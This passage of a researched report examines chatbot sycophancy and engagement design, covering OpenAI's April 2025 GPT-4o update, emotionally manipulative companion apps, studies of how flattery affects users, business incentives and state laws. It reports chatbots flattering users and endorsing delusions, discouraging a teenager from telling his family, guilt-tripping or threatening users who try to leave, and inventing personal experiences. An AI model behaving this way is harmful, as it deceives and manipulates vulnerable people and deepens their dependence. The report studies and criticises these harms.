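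Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend recruiting more representative raters and balancing the data so that models are not rewarded for agreeing with users who need correcting, but they did not train a model on such data. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy arises before preference training, developers would also have to clean up the data used in earlier training. In Yang and colleagues' three models, the four most sycophantic datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning, and datasets that involved personas tended to score high for sycophancy.

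Developers can also adjust a model after training. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy and suppressed it while three models answered 20 test questions. Sycophancy fell in all three, by 5 to 11 points on a 100-point scale, and the answers remained coherent. With so few questions, the reduction was clear in only one model.

Some users would resist training that makes chatbots less flattering. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions of ChatGPT and found that many people thought its praise irritating or harmful, while people who were isolated or coping with trauma often sought it out. A company that made this change could lose some of those users to a more agreeable rival.

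## What deployed chatbots and companion apps have done

Most experiments that train chatbots on approval use simulated users or small models. In 2025 OpenAI explained what had gone wrong when it trained ChatGPT partly on the reactions of real users. Researchers have since studied the tactics chatbots and companion apps use to keep people talking, and how weeks of flattery affect users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

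In early 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI changed its personality and abilities every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update combined many small adjustments to training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored the model's responses on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The weights of those signals shaped what the model learned, much as X's ranking weights shape the order of a feed.

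The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest reply wins. If user approval gets 30% of the weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.68, even though nobody intended to reward flattery.

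OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT, kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on a small share of users. A version known as HH stood out, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that people in the trial liked HH's answers better and were more inclined to use ChatGPT every day.

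Staff who tried HH were less impressed. A member of the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, told the *Times* that HH had felt off to the team, too eager to keep the conversation going and extravagant in its praise of users. OpenAI says that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew.

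OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh good results from users against the doubts of a few colleagues, and they chose to launch.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying examples, including a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT expressed pride and praised the user. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

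### What caused the flattery

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that staff traced the problem to training that gave heavy weight to conversations users had liked. OpenAI's longer account says more cautiously that user feedback probably amplified a shift with several causes. Outsiders can't settle the question. Three months later, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI still had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to check them.

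The new reward signal is unlikely to fully explain the sycophancy, because the version that OpenAI restored, GG from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. In March, he had also begun receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Earlier updates may have used similar feedback, since OpenAI said in its first statement that it normally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help shape its models.

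It is also unclear whether most users disliked HH. The loudest critics may not have been typical, and the people in the trial had liked it, so OpenAI may have withdrawn a version that the majority preferred. If so, the case is a stronger warning about relying on approval than it would be if the trial had been a poor measure of what people wanted.

### Rare harms among hundreds of millions of users

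Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family what he was planning.

Such cases cannot show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because some of these people might have become ill without it. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures estimate how many people show such signs while using ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed.

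A problem affecting fewer than two users in a thousand would barely change the average approval reported in a trial. Similarly, in simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to manipulate 2% of users and still scored well overall. OpenAI's investigators were also not yet searching conversations for psychological distress, although they did search for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

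### A calmer model and a growth target

After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over personality problems even when user trials looked good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusions. The advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

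That month OpenAI also said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

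Return visits are probably a better measure than session length, as the Chai experiment suggested. But HH also did well on return visits. People may come back because a chatbot solved their problem or because it told them they were brilliant, and a count of daily users doesn't show which.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax some restrictions. ChatGPT now lets people choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

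Altman went further in December with a "code red" memo about competition from Google. In it he called for "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. A person who had worked on GPT-4o told them that the earlier shift to such signals had produced a "wow" increase in daily users.

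Within six months of promising to look beyond popularity, OpenAI had a numerical goal for it, and by the end of the year the company was again trying to get more out of the kind of data that had contributed to its chatbot's sycophancy. The growth target does not prove that OpenAI made the chatbot sycophantic again. Faster or more accurate answers could also attract users, and Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* says that the memo also asked for better speed and reliability.

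A small group of users who still wanted the old personality begged Altman not to shut down GPT-4o, and OpenAI considered the wish for more warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to Fortune (2026). TechRadar reports that the company has also taken steps to reduce "teaser-style" phrasing in ChatGPT's replies. Such phrasing might prolong conversations.

### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

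OpenAI presents ChatGPT mainly as a tool, whereas companion apps sell a relationship. In a 2025 study of 1,200 user farewells on six popular companion apps, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that about four in ten received an emotionally manipulative reply. Some replies made the user feel guilty, and others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving.

The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure exaggerates the extra time people spent, because most people send little or nothing after saying goodbye, and a few more messages multiply the total. People kept talking out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that judged the tactics by messages sent that day could overestimate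 their value to its own business.

One of the six apps, which focused on wellness, did not use these tactics at all. A companion app can evidently let users leave without trying to keep them, though the comparison does not show how much business it loses by doing so.

Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who had dated an AI partner, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. Six had formed the relationship with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, so these attachments also form outside apps that advertise romance.

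Participants described AI partners that ended almost every reply with a question, asked for reassurance and said their love was real. When one man told his ChatGPT partner that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after her exams began to doubt her decision while saying goodbye to it.

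Some chatbot partners behaved like abusive human partners. A character on Character.AI, an app where users create characters for others to talk to, insulted a woman and told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. Another woman's companion would pick a fight and block her. She used up her free daily messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more.

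Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these products to keep their users. They define "relationship-based deceptive patterns" as features that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and tend relationships. The quarrels that led to a paywall are the clearest example of how such features could make money.

But chat excerpts don't explain why a chatbot behaved as it did. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of which depicts jealous lovers, and they might imitate that behavior without any training on engagement. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. Participants also chose which excerpts to share, and some had already posted publicly about their relationships, so they may differ from casual users.

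Several participants valued their companions. An autistic man said that talking to a companion chatbot that claimed to be autistic too helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. A woman travelling alone felt less lonely when her companion recommended a restaurant and falsely claimed to have eaten there. Both benefits depended on the chatbot making up personal experiences, so comfort and deception can be hard to separate in these products.

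### What weeks of use do to people

OpenAI and MIT published some of the first large studies of these effects in 2025. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and its humanlike voice mode made no difference.

The month-long study randomly assigned how people interacted with ChatGPT and what kinds of conversation they had. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that the updated report found no significant effects of these conditions. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the link between heavy use and loneliness could mean that ChatGPT made people lonelier or that lonely people used it more.

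Some evidence supports the second explanation. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them for several weeks. Many could not afford therapy or find a therapist. Others had moved away from their friends or did not want to burden them. Most had started with practical tasks such as drafting emails and drifted into personal matters without noticing.

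For most of the users, the chatbot filled gaps in the support they had instead of replacing it. They liked being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged. They also described dependence and one-sided validation, and some kept using the chatbot despite these worries because they had no better option. A company that tracked only return visits might mistake these users for satisfied customers.

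Experiments that change the chatbot's behaviour give better evidence of cause and effect. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict made people less willing to consider their own part in it. But participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated chatbot use by randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to one of three chatbots or to no chatbot. One chatbot affirmed the user's views, another stayed neutral and the third challenged the user's views. All three ran on the same version of GPT-4o, and people with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, with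 all scores on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower (5.51 against 5.70) | 0.20 SD |
| Preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot | Weaker by 0.37 points | 0.19 SD |
| How much better people understood the user than the chatbot did | Smaller gap (0.13 against 0.56) | 0.25 SD |
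| Time spent with other people | No clear change | |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear change | |
| Intellectual humility | No clear change | |

The effects are small. People saw their friends as much as before and felt about as well understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company became less satisfying because the chatbot now nearly matched it. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand their problem.

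The researchers in the three-week study chose dilemmas in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. This made harm easier to detect, because everyday requests give a chatbot fewer chances to endorse a mistake. But the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, and a commercial product that remembers its users might have stronger effects. The sycophantic chatbot did not affect people's emotional well-being differently from the other two.

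Another result, from an additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, appears to conflict with Cheng's. One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less. The choice of comparison might explain some of the difference. Comparing a flattering chatbot with one that pushes back measures the combined effect of praise and the lack of criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot to isolate the effect of praise.

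They also let 500 people try all three chatbots, without labels, and pick one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality, as OpenAI does, may therefore do little to reduce flattery.

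De Freitas and colleagues also found, in other research, that using an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness. But a randomized trial by Jiaming Jiang and others, cited by Chen and Hiniker, found that for some groups of people, an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships. The researchers in these experiments didn't diagnose anyone with an addiction, and a few weeks is too short to distinguish lasting attachment from passing enthusiasm.

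### Subscriptions, advertising and agents

OpenAI argues that subscriptions align its interests with those of its users, because people will keep paying only if ChatGPT helps them. The model of Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues partly supports this, because a platform funded by subscriptions has less reason to offer content that harms its users. But the argument holds only if customers notice the harm. Flattery is a difficult case because many people prefer it and its harm may appear only later, in their other relationships.

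A flat monthly fee removes the direct reward for long conversations. Every reply uses computing power that the company must pay for, so a subscriber who chats all night may be unprofitable. But the company still needs subscribers to renew. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was having trouble with subscribers leaving. Such a company has good reason to fear that users will find its chatbot cold.

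Companies whose companion apps charge for extra messages or explicit images have a more direct incentive to make conversations emotionally intense. For example, the woman who had to pay to make up with her companion would have spent less if it had been calmer.

Advertising brings a chatbot company's incentives closer to those of a social media platform, because each additional message is another opportunity to show an ad. Altman paused OpenAI's advertising plans during the code red, but the company began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It promised that the ads would not influence answers and that it would not optimize for time spent. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would stay ad-free, partly because ads would create an incentive to maximize engagement. Either company could change its policy, and outsiders cannot easily check how much weight engagement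 gets in training.

Personal agents, which carry out tasks for the user, could weaken the link between revenue and conversation. OpenAI's August 2025 statement gave the example of an agent that books a doctor's appointment while the user is away from the app. A business that charges for completed tasks gains little from idle chat. But an agent that chooses what to buy could earn its maker money by favouring certain sellers. Measuring session length or testing for flattery would not reveal this kind of manipulation.

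### Laws aimed at companion apps

The first US state laws on companion apps rely heavily on notices. Since November 2025, New York has required the apps to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person, and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. A California law that took effect in January 2026 has similar rules and also requires apps to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

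An early draft of the California law would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

Reminders that a companion is virtual may not achieve much by themselves. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that he still felt she existed. Reminders also don't stop an app from guilt-tripping users who say goodbye. A bill introduced in Washington state in January 2026 proposed to ban such techniques for minors, including feigning loneliness or guilt when the user tries to end a conversation.

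Rules about behaviour are harder to enforce than rules that require notices, because a regulator must decide when "I'll miss you" becomes manipulation. Existing consumer law may cover some of the clearer cases. Chen and Hiniker point to Match Group, a dating company that used messages about supposed admirers to sell subscriptions. A permanent order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, now restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires it to simplify cancellation. But those messages misled people about whether a real person was interested in them, while many users of companion apps know their partner is software.

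### What carries over from social media

The GPT-4o case repeated several steps in Facebook's history. Facebook and OpenAI each had a measure that was easy to count and roughly tracked what users valued. They tested changes on a small group and favoured those that raised the measure, even when staff could see a problem it did not capture. Both also found that a safer product could be less popular. Facebook's strongest demotion of posts that were "bad for the world" reduced visits, and OpenAI's head of ChatGPT complained that GPT-5 was not connecting with people.

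The effects on a platform's culture do not carry over to chatbots so easily, because a private chat has no audience and no rival posters learn from its success. This makes the effects of chatbots easier to study in one respect. Experiments on feeds miss what happens when every poster adapts to a new rule. A chatbot trial with a few thousand people can capture more of the total effect, because what a chatbot writes to one person does not depend directly on which chatbot that person's friends use.

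Users still influence one another indirectly, because companies pool user ratings. In April 2025, thumbs-up ratings from some users made a chatbot more flattering to everyone who used it, including people who had never clicked a thumbs-up.

Chatbot conversations are private, which makes them harder for outsiders to scrutinize. Researchers can compare a ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one, but chatbot replies have no equivalent baseline. A single reply can also look harmless to someone who hasn't seen the months of conversation before it. The flattery of April 2025 was obvious enough for users to mock, but they might not have complained about a subtler version.

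Li, Jiang and Liu describe a possible feedback loop in which agreeable replies encourage a person to return and reveal more. The chatbot adapts its replies to those details and stores them for use in later conversations about work, money or relationships. If the company has a hidden aim, such as selling something, the chatbot can use information about the person's insecurities to advance that aim. They argue that this loop could be tighter than the one in a feed because a chatbot can write a new argument to answer the user's latest objection.

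No study has shown the complete loop in operation, though separate studies support some of the links. People prefer flattering chatbots, and models agree with users more when given a profile of the user. The last step, in which a chatbot exploits a known weakness, has appeared in training experiments with simulated users. To test the whole sequence, researchers would need to assign people to chatbots with different training and memory settings for months, then track what they disclosed, how the chatbot used it and whether their decisions changed. Only chatbot companies now have the data and users to do this at scale, and the study would require close monitoring of very private conversations.
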